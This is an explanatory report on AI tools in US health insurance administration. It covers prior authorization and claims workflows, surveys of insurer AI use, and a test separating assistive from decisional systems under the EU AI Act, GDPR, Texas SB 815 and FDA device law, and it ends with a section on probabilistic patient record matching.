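# AI Tools That Assist Rather Than Decide in Health Administration

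## How claims, authorization requests and records are processed

Health administration is the office work that surrounds medical care: confirming that a patient has insurance, asking the insurer for approval, keeping the record of the visit, billing for it and settling billing disputes. In the United States, most of this work passes between a provider (a hospital, clinic or doctor) and a payer. The payer may be a private insurer or a public program such as Medicare, mainly for people over 65, or Medicaid, for people with low incomes. Both sides now use artificial intelligence for some of this work. Some of the software only fills in a form or finds a missing page, but some affects whether the payer covers care at all, and an error there can leave a patient untreated or in debt.

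CAQH (2025), an industry body that tracks administrative transactions, puts their yearly volume in US medical care at 68.8 billion and the cost of handling them at $75.3 billion. A transaction can be as small as one query about whether a patient's coverage is active.

### The basic terms

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of care, which the provider must obtain before giving it. In concurrent review, the insurer checks care that is still going on. After giving care, the provider sends the insurer a claim, which is a request for payment. In claims review, the insurer decides whether to pay and how much.

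Many of these checks assess medical necessity, the standard that care must be appropriate for the patient's condition. Such checking, at any stage, is commonly called utilization review, but state and federal definitions differ, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) from KFF, a health policy research organization. A decision to deny, reduce or end coverage of care is called an adverse determination or, in plain language, a denial.

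KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* uses public data on plans that people buy through the federal insurance marketplace. The data cover only claims sent after care, so they leave out patients whose insurer refused a request in advance and who then went without care.

### One injection, from order to appeal

For example, a patient has pain that runs from the lower back down one leg. The doctor suspects an irritated nerve root and orders an epidural steroid injection, which puts an anti-inflammatory drug into the space around the spinal nerves.

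Front-desk staff first send the insurer an eligibility query with the patient's member number and the procedure's billing code, to find out whether the coverage is active and whether the procedure needs authorization. A mistyped number or a lapsed policy can make every later step fail. The billing code is also not always enough to tell whether authorization is needed. Code 62323 has more than one use, and according to the radiologists' society ACR, Medicare's WISeR pilot reviews it only when it is used for an epidural steroid injection. A check based only on the code would hold up patients who need no approval.

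The doctor also writes up the visit, or corrects a draft from an ambient scribe, software that turns the conversation in the room into a note. The note has to include the facts that the insurer's policy requires. For its commercial plans, UnitedHealthcare covers the injection when the history and physical exam show radicular pain (pain travelling along a nerve) and at least four weeks of conservative treatment, such as drugs, have not relieved it. Capital Blue Cross' *Epidural Steroid Injections for Back Pain*, in force since May 2026, also requires the four weeks, and requires the doctor to guide the needle by fluoroscopy, a live X-ray. The problem with a note is usually an omission. If the patient spent six weeks in physical therapy at another clinic and the note reads only "failed conservative care", the record does not show the therapy.

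Next, someone in the doctor's office assembles the authorization request. Insurers have no direct access to the medical record, so they work from summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). One questionnaire for this procedure, *Epidural Steroid Injections*, has boxes for the number of sessions in the same spinal region over a rolling 12 months, the number of lumbar sessions in the last six months, and whether the injection is part of a planned series of three that goes ahead regardless of response. A clerk who counts a neck injection in the lumbar total can change the information the insurer reviews without any doctor noticing.

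A repeat injection needs more evidence. Noridian, a contractor that handles Medicare claims in California, Nevada, Hawaii and the Pacific territories, sets out its coverage rule in *Epidural Steroid Injections for Pain Management (L39240)* (2026). The earlier text required at least 50% sustained improvement in pain or function for at least three months, measured from baseline on the same scale. A doctor who recorded pain out of ten in January and a disability score in April could not compare the two. Noridian revised that sentence on April 9, 2026, and any software with the old wording built in needed an update the same day.

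At the insurer, staff or software match the request to a member, check that no pages are missing and compare the facts with the policy. The insurer can then approve the request, deny it or ask for more information. Much of the trouble at this stage comes from how information is sent. CAQH reports that medical plans handle 98% of claims fully electronically, but only 40% of prior authorizations and 24% of attachments, the supporting records sent with either one. The share for attachments was 32% a year before. The rest involve portals, fax, mail or telephone at some stage. If a page documenting a treatment is lost in a fax, the insurer can't tell from the remaining pages that the treatment took place.

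The injection takes only one visit, so concurrent review does not apply. It would apply if the patient had surgery and then spent weeks in a rehabilitation hospital, where the insurer would check during the stay whether more days were necessary.

Afterwards, a coder turns the doctor's note into billing codes and the billing office sends the claim. If the patient has two insurers, the insurers must work out which of them pays first. The insurer then adjudicates the claim, or decides whether to pay and how much. It checks whether the coverage was active, whether the claim is a duplicate, whether the code matches the authorization, and what price the contract sets. A code that differs from the authorized one can hold up payment for care the insurer had already approved. The provider receives a remittance advice explaining the payment, and the patient receives an Explanation of Benefits letter.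 Under CMS's *0119-Epidural Steroid Injection*, Medicare's auditors can review an injection's medical necessity and paperwork even after it has been paid for.

If a claim or request is denied at any stage, the patient or doctor can appeal, first to the plan and then, with private coverage, to an independent reviewer. They need the stated reason for the denial, the policy and the record. Most never appeal. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to letters that patients cannot understand. Yet insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits, reverse most of the denials that are appealed.

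### Medical and administrative denials

Two letters refusing the same injection can rest on quite different grounds. In a medical denial the insurer has judged the patient's condition against the standard of medical necessity and found, say, that two weeks of anti-inflammatory drugs were too short a trial. An administrative denial involves no such judgment. The plan may exclude the procedure for everyone, the office may have skipped the authorization, or a form may lack a signature. (CGS's *Spinal Pain Management*, a Medicare contractor's fact sheet, sends doctors to the signature requirements for just this kind of procedure.)

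A denial for a missing signature calls for a corrected form, while contesting a medical denial means arguing that the patient needs the care. KFF points out that most state laws on AI in utilization review apply to decisions about medical necessity and may not cover administrative ones.

In practice, errors in handling paperwork can affect medical decisions. If an insurer never receives a patient's therapy notes, its letter may well call an injection not medically necessary because nothing documents four weeks of treatment. *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, gives examples of reasons that federal regulators accept as specific enough for a denial. They include documentation that did not support the plan of care and a claim history showing that the patient had already received a similar service. Both reasons sound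 medical, but either could come from a clerical error, so a tool that only handles paperwork can still do harm.

### Three kinds of software

The oldest kind of tool follows fixed rules that a person writes in advance. One rule might notify the office when a plan does not require authorization for a code. Another might approve a request when the form shows four weeks of treatment and meets the other criteria. KFF notes that insurers have used such decision trees to generate approvals for some time. The same input always gives the same output, and an auditor can look up the rule that produced it. But the rules can use only facts that someone has already entered in a field, and an error in a rule remains until someone corrects it.

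Developers train predictive models on thousands of past requests or claims and their outcomes. The models then score how likely a new one is to meet the criteria, be a duplicate, or succeed on appeal. Insurers answering a state regulators' survey in early 2025 described models that flag claims at risk of over- or underpayment for a person to check, and one model meant either to approve an authorization automatically or to send it to ordinary human review. Mello and colleagues warn that a model trained on an insurer's past denials treats them all as correct, including the mistaken ones. Predictive models also give little explanation for a low score, and the records behind the scores often lack facts such as whether anyone at home can help the patient.

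Language models are the newest kind of tool. They are trained on very large amounts of text and can turn free prose into structured facts or write new prose. For example, they can extract the dates of physical therapy from a scanned chart, match the chart to the right request, condense forty pages of notes into one, or draft a letter. Providers use them to write visit notes and authorization requests. Patients can use them too. KFF describes free and paid services that generate appeal letters from the patient's records, the plan documents and clinical guidelines. The models' characteristic error is to produce a fluent statement that the chart does not support. Mello and colleagues, who assessed tools of this kind at Stanford's own hospitals, found that some of the administrative staff using them knew very little about how they work or where they go wrong.

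A single request can pass through three kinds of tool. A language model extracts "six weeks of physical therapy" from the chart, a rule compares that with the required four weeks, and a predictive model estimates whether the case is routine. If the language model took the six weeks from an episode three years ago, the rule will be applied correctly but to the wrong treatment.

### How widely insurers use AI

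The best count of health insurers using AI comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of state insurance regulators. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* covers 93 companies, and 78 of them, or 84%, used AI for some purpose. Sixteen states sent the questionnaire to insurers that had earned over $250 million in premiums nationwide in 2023 or held a significant share of a market in one of those states. They sent it on October 31, 2024, with answers due by January 22, 2025.

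The 84% figure depends on the regulators' definition of AI, which included ordinary regression models but excluded scorecards that map facts to decisions in a fixed way. The figure therefore includes some quite traditional statistics and provides little information about the first of the three kinds of software.

Mello and colleagues report from the survey that 37% of insurers were using AI for prior authorization, 44% for claims adjudication and 56% for utilization management, the wider business of managing how much care members use. The counts in the regulators' own report suggest that these figures include companies that were not yet using AI. For prior authorization, 18 companies had AI in production and another 16 expected to within a year, which together make 34 of 93, or 37%. The same sum reproduces the other two figures. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)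 Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), the regulators' summary, gives different percentages, which match the share in production among companies that had any use or plan for the task.

| Task | In production (companies) | Expected within a year (companies) | In production, % of all 93 | In production or within a year, % of all 93 | In production, % of companies with any use or plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
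| Prior authorization | 18 | 16 | 19 | 37 | 29 |
| Claims adjudication | 31 | 10 | 33 | 44 | 62 |
| Utilization, severity and quality management | 42 | 10 | 45 | 56 | 70 |

On this reading about one large insurer in five was running AI on prior authorization at the start of 2025.

The survey also counted AI used to review requests for approval separately from AI used to review them for denial. Of the 76 companies selling individual coverage, 52 (68%) were using, planning or exploring AI for approval, and 29 of those had it in production. For denial, the total was nine (12%), with four in production. These figures come from the companies' own descriptions of their tools to their regulators.

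Newer surveys report higher AI use but are much smaller. CAQH's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chartbook Module* (2025), based on answers from summer 2025, reports that nearly 60% of medical plans and about a quarter of providers use AI. It also reports that 78% of medical plans use AI to process authorization requests, a figure that can only refer to the plans already using AI. Its task figures for medical plans are all multiples of one-ninth, so they seem to be based on about nine companies. Rosanes's *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* reports that 97% of payer respondents were piloting or using AI in a summer 2026 poll that the payment company Cotiviti published with MedCity News. Only 70 executives took part, some 30 of them from payers. Most large insurers probably now use AI somewhere, but it is still uncertain how many let it act on authorization requests.

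### Why both sides automate

The most obvious reason to send authorization requests electronically is to save staff time. Physicians complete 39 requests a week, according to American Medical Association figures cited in *Health plans report 11% reduction in prior authorization* (Myshko, 2026). CAQH (2026) estimates that a provider saves 15 minutes on each request by sending it electronically instead of by fax, email or mail. If all 39 were now sent by those older methods, switching would save nearly ten hours a week for each physician. The actual saving is smaller because many requests are already electronic.

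Insurers also handle a large volume of requests, most of them easy to decide. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy, so reviewers spend much of the day confirming approvals that were never in doubt. The industry wants at least 80% of electronic approvals to come back in real time by 2027, according to *How payers are ’embracing AI’s benefits’* from Becker's. Insurers have also dropped some requirements. Their trade groups, using data from their own members, claim 6.5 million fewer prior authorizations following a 2025 pledge, according to Axios' *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges* (2026).

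Since January 1, 2026, a rule from CMS (2024), the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, has required many payers to answer urgent authorization requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven calendar days. They must also give a specific reason for any denial. Manatt notes that an extension can bring the seven days to 14 in total. The time limits apply to Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program. They do not cover federal marketplace plans, employer plans or requests for drugs. In April 2026, CMS (2026) proposed extending the time limits to federal marketplace plans from October 2027 and setting limits for drug requests, as short as 24 hours in some programs.

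Seven days is little time to process a faxed request if a page is missing and someone has to ask for it. From January 2027, the same payers must also run an electronic interface that lists which services need authorization and what documents to send, and transmits requests and answers. Software can process structured requests far more easily than faxes, so the rule is likely to speed up its use by both payers and providers.

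It is unclear whether all this reduces the total work. Healthcare Economist (2026) finds that AI mostly automates the simplest authorization cases, which were already the cheapest to handle, and that the cost of each request is falling while the number of exchanges rises. One provider quoted there complains that "bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing." Health system and insurance leaders were more pessimistic at a meeting held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute early in 2026. *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts*, TechTarget's account of that meeting, reports that early use of AI in authorization and billing is pushing medical spending up and that payers are responding with lower rates.

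## What separates an assistive system from a decisional one

Most of the software that providers and insurers use for authorization requests handles paperwork, but some of it determines whether the patient gets care. A system is assistive if its output leaves a person's entitlement unchanged until someone with authority has judged the case. It is decisional if its output determines the outcome, in law or in practice, whether or not a person signs it.

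The words "in practice" cause most of the trouble. Anyone can check whether a doctor signed a denial. It is much harder to find out whether the doctor judged the case or just agreed with what was on the screen. Four questions about the workflow help more than the signature does:

1. What happens if nobody acts on the output?
2. Can the output leave a patient worse off?
3. Can the person in charge see the evidence and depart from the output at no cost?
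4. Can the effect be noticed and undone?

One way to identify a system's default is to ask what happens when nobody responds to its output. For example, software may flag a claim as possibly containing an error, and the flag may go unread over a long weekend. If the insurer still pays the claim on time, the flag alone doesn't affect payment. If payment waits until someone clears the flag, the software has delayed it without anyone agreeing to the delay.

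Whether software can leave a patient worse off depends on which outcomes it can produce. Harm to the patient includes delays and unexpected bills. Software that can only approve an injection or pass the request to a nurse is decisional for the approvals, because it settles those cases alone. Mistaken approvals mostly cost the insurer money, though the patient may have an injection that does no good, or the insurer may try to recover the payment later.

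The person in charge needs both the evidence and the freedom to disagree. The evidence must include the therapy notes, not just a model's summary of them. An employer can usually limit that freedom without forbidding disagreement, simply by making it slow. If agreeing takes one click but disagreeing takes a written justification and a talk with a supervisor, a reviewer with sixty files to close by evening has a reason to agree.

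Finally, some effects are easier to reverse than others. An insurer can pay a wrongly held claim a month late, but it can't give back three weeks of missed rehabilitation. Patients also can't appeal if they never learn that their request was ranked last because of a score.

A system is decisional if its output takes effect against the patient when no one acts. If a person has to act first, the system is still decisional when the output can hurt the patient and that person lacks the evidence or the freedom to disagree. Whether anyone can notice and undo the effect doesn't change the classification, but it does change how much harm an error can do, and so how much checking the system needs.

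### Five outputs under the test

Correcting a postcode is one of the most clearly assistive things software can do. If nobody acts, the new postcode stays in place, and in nearly every case the letters now arrive. Staff can restore the old postcode if the software keeps it. But a wrong correction can send a denial letter to a stranger while the time to appeal runs out. If a plan covers only people who live in certain counties and uses the postcode to check eligibility, the change can also end someone's coverage.

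Whether a "likely duplicate" flag assists or decides depends on what the billing system does next. Suppose a hospital bills two chest X-rays for one patient on the same day, and both took place. A clerk who sees the two claims side by side and can release the second with a click is using an assistive tool. The tool becomes decisional if an office sets the system to reject the second claim after ten days unless someone clears it, even if the flag's wording stays the same.

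A low priority score can make a request wait without anyone taking any action. The score determines how long the patient waits but doesn't change what the patient is entitled to. It hardly matters if reviewers reach every request the same day. For payers under the federal time limits, the seven-day deadline for standard requests limits the harm from delay, though the deadline can be extended. Where those limits don't apply, the maximum wait may be much longer. The delay is also hard to notice because insurers don't have to notify patients of their place in the queue.

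A denial letter drafted by software already contains an outcome and the reasons for it, even though it is not sent until someone signs it. A reviewer who agrees only has to sign, while one who has doubts must open the chart, find the therapy notes and start an approval from scratch. This difference in effort can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own examination would have shown it to be wrong. The letter is assistive if the reviewer has the chart open and can approve the request as quickly as sign the denial. It is more clearly assistive if a physician decides first and the software only writes up the decision.

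When a model estimates that a patient recovering from hip surgery will need 16 days in a rehabilitation hospital, we can't tell from the number alone whether the system is assistive or decisional.

### One model in two workflows

If the hospital uses the prediction, staff book transport for day 16, order a walking frame and tell the family. On day 15 the patient still can't manage stairs, so the therapist keeps the patient longer and staff cancel the transport. The wrong prediction has very little effect.

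Now suppose an insurer uses the same prediction, from the same model and input, to set the date coverage ends. Unless a reviewer extends coverage, payment stops on day 16. The treating doctor has to argue for each further day, the reviewer may see the prediction and a short summary but not the patient, and an appeal won two weeks later comes too late for the therapy. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) summarizes a 2023 class action that accuses UnitedHealthcare of using a model, nH Predict, to override treating physicians.

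A model that scores how likely a request is to meet the insurer's policy can be assistive or decisional, depending on a few lines of configuration. One insurer approves every request that scores above 0.95 and sends the rest to nurses, who don't see the score. Another uses the same model but also sends every request that scores below 0.20 to a separate queue, where a denial letter is already prepared.

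A system can change from assistive to decisional without any change to its software. If an insurer halves its reviewing staff while the number of files stays the same, each reviewer has half as much time per file and rarely opens the patient's chart. A vendor can therefore call a product assistive only if the buyer uses it in a particular way, which is a problem for any law that classifies products before sale.

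### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, which the provider (the company that develops the system) has to assess before putting the system on the market. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. High-risk systems are not banned, but they must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight.

Three entries on the list concern health care. One covers systems that public authorities, or companies acting on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public services, including health care, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those services. Another covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The third covers emergency calls and the triage of emergency patients.

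The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) places private insurers' software that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid, or calculates the payment, outside the high-risk entry for insurance. It accepts that the outcome might still affect people's enjoyment of their insurance. Software that helps refuse home care is therefore high-risk for a public patient but may not be under a private policy. The boundary between public and private bodies is not always clear, because a private body can count as a public authority if it performs a service of public interest and holds special legal powers. Some statutory health funds may qualify.

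A system on the list can still escape the high-risk class by meeting any one of four conditions in the European Commission's *Article 6*, the official text:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. Turning free text into structured data, sorting documents into fixed categories and detecting duplicates are the standard examples, and the draft guidelines add flagging incomplete forms so that staff can return them. Software that marks documents as "useful" or "less useful", or scores them, goes too far.
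- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished. Software may tidy the language of a written decision, for instance, if the change leaves everybody's rights and money where they were.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. It may point out that a finished decision is unlike earlier ones, but a person has to review the case properly before anything changes.
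- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing a file or finding the relevant legal provisions. A recommendation on the individual case is no longer preparatory.

None of the four helps if the system performs profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behavior. Sorting applicants by age isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting a patient's length of stay almost certainly is, because it forecasts something about that patient's health.

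The European Commission also doesn't let a provider take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring a human somewhere in the process. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the software's own task is small.

The draft's examples on public benefits make it clearer how small. A chatbot that gives a case handler a fact from the file, such as the applicant's age, is exempt, but one that answers legal questions about that applicant's eligibility is high-risk. Software that flags applications for possible irregularities or fraud is high-risk even though a person investigates each one, because the flag can lead to delay or suspension. The same holds for software that assesses whether an outside body should examine a health care application in depth, even if a case handler decides to forward it. These examples fit the four questions well because they take into account what happens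 to the applicant before a person signs the decision.

The draft is more lenient toward summaries. It exempts software that summarizes medical reports for a handler who will grant or deny health benefits, provided the handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If a summary omits six weeks of physical therapy, a handler will find them only by reading the reports, but a handler with time to do that would have less need of the summary. The provider claims the exemption before selling the software, but only the office that buys it can ensure that handlers review the reports.

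The draft also treats several components as one system if together they materially influence an individual decision, so a provider can't split a system into harmless pieces. The same rule applies to AI agents that work through linked actions. In the earlier example of a request that passes through a language model, a rule and a predictive model, extracting the weeks of therapy might qualify as a narrow procedural task on its own, but not as part of that chain.

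The Act is stricter about approvals than the four questions are. It treats a public authority's system as high-risk even if the system only grants benefits, partly because the authority may later revoke or reclaim a benefit that the software granted by mistake. That concern is fair for public benefits, since people may have to repay money they have already spent. It applies less to an injection approved in advance, unless the insurer keeps the right to reopen the approval.

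Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that used an exemption to get around the rules.

The duties for Annex III systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. The new date is December 2, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). High-risk AI inside products that fall under EU product-safety law has until August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The guidelines are also late. The Act required them by February 2, 2026, but the European Commission published a draft on May 19 and promised a final version by the end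 of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The examples in the draft could still change before then.

### When a score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it regulates decisions rather than products. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions where a contract requires them, where EU or national law authorizes them with safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. Even then, they may be based on health data only if the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

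The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, narrowed the apparently large loophole created by the word "solely". The loophole arises because one click by a clerk seems to put a human into the decision.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned a woman down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and demanded that it erase the entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

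The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument that a credit score merely assists a bank's decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and it relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the score played a determining role in whether the bank lent, the court held that producing the score was itself the automated decision.

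The Court also considered what would follow if the score were only a "preparatory act" and the bank's refusal the sole decision. SCHUFA would not have to tell the applicant how it calculated the score, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not tell them, because it generally doesn't know.

Suppose a vendor supplies a European insurer with predicted lengths of stay, and the insurer stops paying on the predicted day in almost every case. Under the Court's reasoning, the vendor's prediction would probably be a decision under Article 22, so the vendor would need one of the exceptions and would have to give the patient an explanation. This matters most for private claims handling, which the AI Act's list leaves out. However, the Court's case concerned loans, and applying its reasoning to rehabilitation is an inference. The case also involved three separate parties, so an insurer that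 built the model itself would raise a somewhat different question.

The reasoning also depends heavily on the facts. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the score counted as a decision because of a finding about how banks behaved. A score that its users often disregarded might not count as one. The ruling requires that a third party "draws strongly" on the score, but a commentary on Mondaq notes that how strongly is still unsettled. Refusal in 99% of low-score cases would surely be enough, but it is unclear whether 70% would be.

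### "Wholly or partly" in Texas

Texas Senate Bill 815 of 2025, *An Act relating to the use of certain automated systems*, tries to separate assistive systems from decisional ones. It forbids companies that do utilization review from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", but does not prohibit using such systems for "administrative support or fraud-detection functions". The Act applies to health plans that insurers issue or renew from January 1, 2026.

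The bill's drafting history shows how much the choice of verbs matters. As first introduced in the Texas Legislature, it only barred using an AI algorithm as the "sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care, so one human signature might have been enough to comply. In March 2025 a Senate committee replaced it with a much stricter text, Schwertner and Cook's *S.B. No. 815* (2025), which would have banned using automated systems "in any way" to suggest, recommend or assist in making a denial and allowed only a suitable clinician with a Texas license to make one. The final version kept "wholly or partly" and dropped the rest of that language.

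The text of the Texas Act doesn't settle whether software may recommend a denial that a doctor then adopts. An insurer will argue that it may, because legislators removed "suggest" and "recommend" from the ban on purpose. But the Act still defines an automated decision system as one that can "make, suggest, or recommend" determinations. There would be little reason to include systems that only recommend unless a recommendation could amount to partly making the decision. This second argument seems somewhat better.

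The ban has two other limits that are easier to interpret. The Act defines an adverse determination as a finding that care is experimental or not medically necessary or appropriate, so the ban doesn't cover denials on administrative grounds. It also doesn't cover delays, although the first version mentioned them. The Kansas Legislative Research Department summarizes the law as letting payers use AI only for administrative support or fraud detection. That overstates the restriction, because the section restricts denials but not automated approvals.

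The two laws treat the five outputs differently. The table assumes that a public authority uses the software when deciding on someone's care for the AI Act, and that an insurer uses it when reviewing medical necessity for Texas. The entries apply the laws' texts to these examples and are not rulings.

| Output | EU AI Act (with the draft guidelines) | Texas SB 815 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected postcode | Exempt as a narrow procedural task | Allowed as administrative support |
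| "Likely duplicate" flag | Exempt if it only marks duplicates; high-risk if it sends the application for investigation | Allowed as administrative support or fraud detection |
| Priority score | High-risk if it affects who gets care or when | Allowed, since a delay is not an adverse determination |
| Predicted length of stay | High-risk, with no exemption because of profiling | Banned if it makes any part of the denial |
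| Drafted denial letter | High-risk if the software proposes the refusal; exempt if it polishes a finished decision | Banned if the software chose the refusal; probably allowed if a physician chose it first |

### What "administrative" means in device law

The Texas Act doesn't define "administrative support", but federal law on medical devices uses the same phrase broadly. In December 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the device requirements that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) quotes the exclusion for "administrative support of a health care facility". The list that follows includes billing and appointment schedules, but also the analysis of past claims to predict future use of care and "determination of health benefit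 eligibility".

"Eligibility" here probably means whether a patient has active coverage, though the wording isn't limited to that. An insurer is not a health care facility in the ordinary sense, so some insurers' tools may have to rely on the simpler argument that software for judging coverage does not diagnose or treat anyone. Either way, the exclusion does not depend on whether the software can cause a patient to go without treatment, because device law covers products for diagnosing and treating disease, not refusals to pay.

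The exclusion has limits. The FDA can bring a function back under device law if it finds serious harm to health reasonably likely and meets certain procedural conditions. Laboratory software that flags a test result as out of range is still a device, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*. A notice about a patient's potassium level can therefore come under device law, while software that determines whether the patient has benefits does not. That makes sense for a regulator of medical products, but it means a buyer learns almost nothing about whether a tool assists or decides when a vendor calls it "administrative" and "not a medical device."

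### Whether the line is only one of degree

An experienced file reviewer might object that no tool is purely assistive, and that the label may only mean nobody has measured the tool's influence. A summary determines what the reviewer reads first. Software that puts the therapy notes on page 31 makes them easier to miss. Even approve-only automation, where software can approve a request or pass it to a person but cannot deny it, has some influence, because the reviewer knows the software approved none of the files they receive.

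Much of this objection is right, and it weakens the idea that a reviewer can depart from an output "at no cost", since doing so always takes some time or effort, if only a minute to think again. The objection also explains why a reviewer who receives extracted facts, a summary, a score and a draft letter may have nothing left to judge, although each tool would look harmless alone. This is a good reason to apply the test to the whole chain of tools, as the draft EU guidelines do.

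But some parts of the test have yes-or-no answers, such as whether coverage ends on day 16 if nobody acts and whether the software has permission to issue a denial. An auditor can check these in the system's settings without any theory of how reviewers think, and the answers are enough to classify the worst designs.

A company can measure how much the software influences its reviewers by giving the same 100 files to comparable reviewers, some with the software's output and some without it. In an invented example, if reviewers denied 12 requests without the output and 30 with it, the output would account for a net 18 extra denials. This is a better measure than how often reviewers agree with the software, because two competent judges working separately will also agree most of the time. The finding in the SCHUFA case was closer to an agreement rate. It was persuasive there because a bank may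 know little about an applicant beyond the score, but it would be weaker evidence of influence on a reviewer who had read the full chart.

The terms "materially influence" in the AI Act, "draws strongly" in the SCHUFA judgment and "partly" in Texas law all leave room for argument about how much influence makes a tool decisional, so the status of summaries and priority scores will stay in dispute. An insurer that can't tell whether such a tool is assistive or decisional should probably treat it as decisional wherever the patient could not make up the lost care later.

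## Cleaning and completing records

Before anyone can judge an authorization request or price a claim, staff or software must correct errors such as a wrong postcode, put names and dates into a common format, match records that belong to the same patient, remove duplicates, extract facts from documents and fill in missing information. Most of these changes don't affect the patient's entitlement, but a few can determine whether the insurer covers the care.

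### Standardizing fields

Suppose the patient with back pain had physical therapy at a clinic and now needs an injection at a hospital. The hospital lists her as Katherine O'Neill of 12 Oak Avenue, born 04/03/1961. The clinic lists her as ONEILL, KATE, 12 Oak Ave, born 1961-04-03. Software can drop the apostrophe, shorten "Avenue" to "AVE" and write both dates in the same format. *Evaluation of real-world referential and probabilistic patient matching* (Grannis, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes steps like these in software tested on records from Indiana. That software also discards placeholders, such as the name "BABY BOY" or a Social Security number made up of nines, because they would make different people's records look alike.

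Standardizing can add errors. If the software reads the hospital's date with the day first, as Europeans write it, the patient's birthday moves from April 3 to March 4. Both are real dates, so a check for impossible values won't catch the mistake.

### Matching records of the same person

The simplest matching rule links two records only if certain fields agree exactly, so a single typing error can separate a patient from her therapy notes. Probabilistic matching tolerates some disagreement by giving each field a score. The statisticians Fellegi and Sunter published the standard method in 1969.

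For each field, m is the chance of agreement when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move, marry and mistype. The chance of agreement between two strangers is u. A field that agrees adds log2(m/u) to the pair's score, and a field that disagrees adds log2((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. Here is an invented pair in which everything agrees except the postcode:

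| Field | m | u | Result | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | Agrees | log2(0.95/0.001) | +9.9 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.0001 | Agrees | log2(0.97/0.0001) | +13.2 |
| Sex | 0.98 | 0.5 | Agrees | log2(0.98/0.5) | +1.0 |
| Postcode | 0.90 | 0.01 | Disagrees | log2(0.10/0.99) | −3.3 |
| Total | | | | | 20.8 |

A match on sex adds almost nothing because two strangers' records match on it half the time. Each extra point doubles the evidence, so a total of 20.8 means this pattern is about 1.8 million times as likely if the records belong to one person as if they belong to two strangers.

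Whether that score is conclusive depends on how many other people are in the records. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that the method is easier to interpret as a probability that the records match. If exactly one of the 20,000 people in a clinic's files is the right patient, a score of 20.8 makes the match about 99% likely. In a state register of a million people, the same score makes it only about 65% likely.

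Software can't score every possible pair of records. Grannis and colleagues worked with 47 million registration records, which would make about 1.1 quadrillion pairs, so they looked mainly at pairs that shared a combination of details, such as a surname and birth date or a first name and phone number. That left 324 million pairs. With this shortcut, known as blocking, the software never compares two records of the same person if they share none of the chosen combinations.

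The scoring fails for twins. Twin sisters who live together share a surname, birth date, sex and postcode, so their records score 30.6 points, far more than the 20.8 for one woman who has moved house. Adding first names doesn't help enough. With an m of 0.95 and a u of 0.005, two different first names take off only 4.3 points and leave the twins at 26.3.

The score fails for twins because u describes unrelated people. The method also adds up the fields as if each agreed or disagreed independently, but being born together into one household makes several of the twins' fields agree at once.

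The usual remedy is a separate rule. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, a study of English hospital data, accepted a score above 22.8 only if neither the national patient number nor the hospital's own number disagreed. It let the national numbers differ if the score was above 35 and nothing in the record indicated a multiple birth. The national and hospital numbers were the only fields that could tell twins apart. Pew Charitable Trusts (2018) describes what can happen without such a safeguard: staff recorded an 11-month-old's care in her twin sister's file, and the health system failed to recover $43,000 from the insurer.

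Fellegi and Sunter's rule for linking records compares each pair's score with two thresholds. Software links pairs above the upper threshold, keeps pairs below the lower one apart, and sends those in between to a clerk. An organization first chooses how many false links and missed links it will tolerate. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that, for those error rates, the rule sends as few pairs as possible to the clerk.

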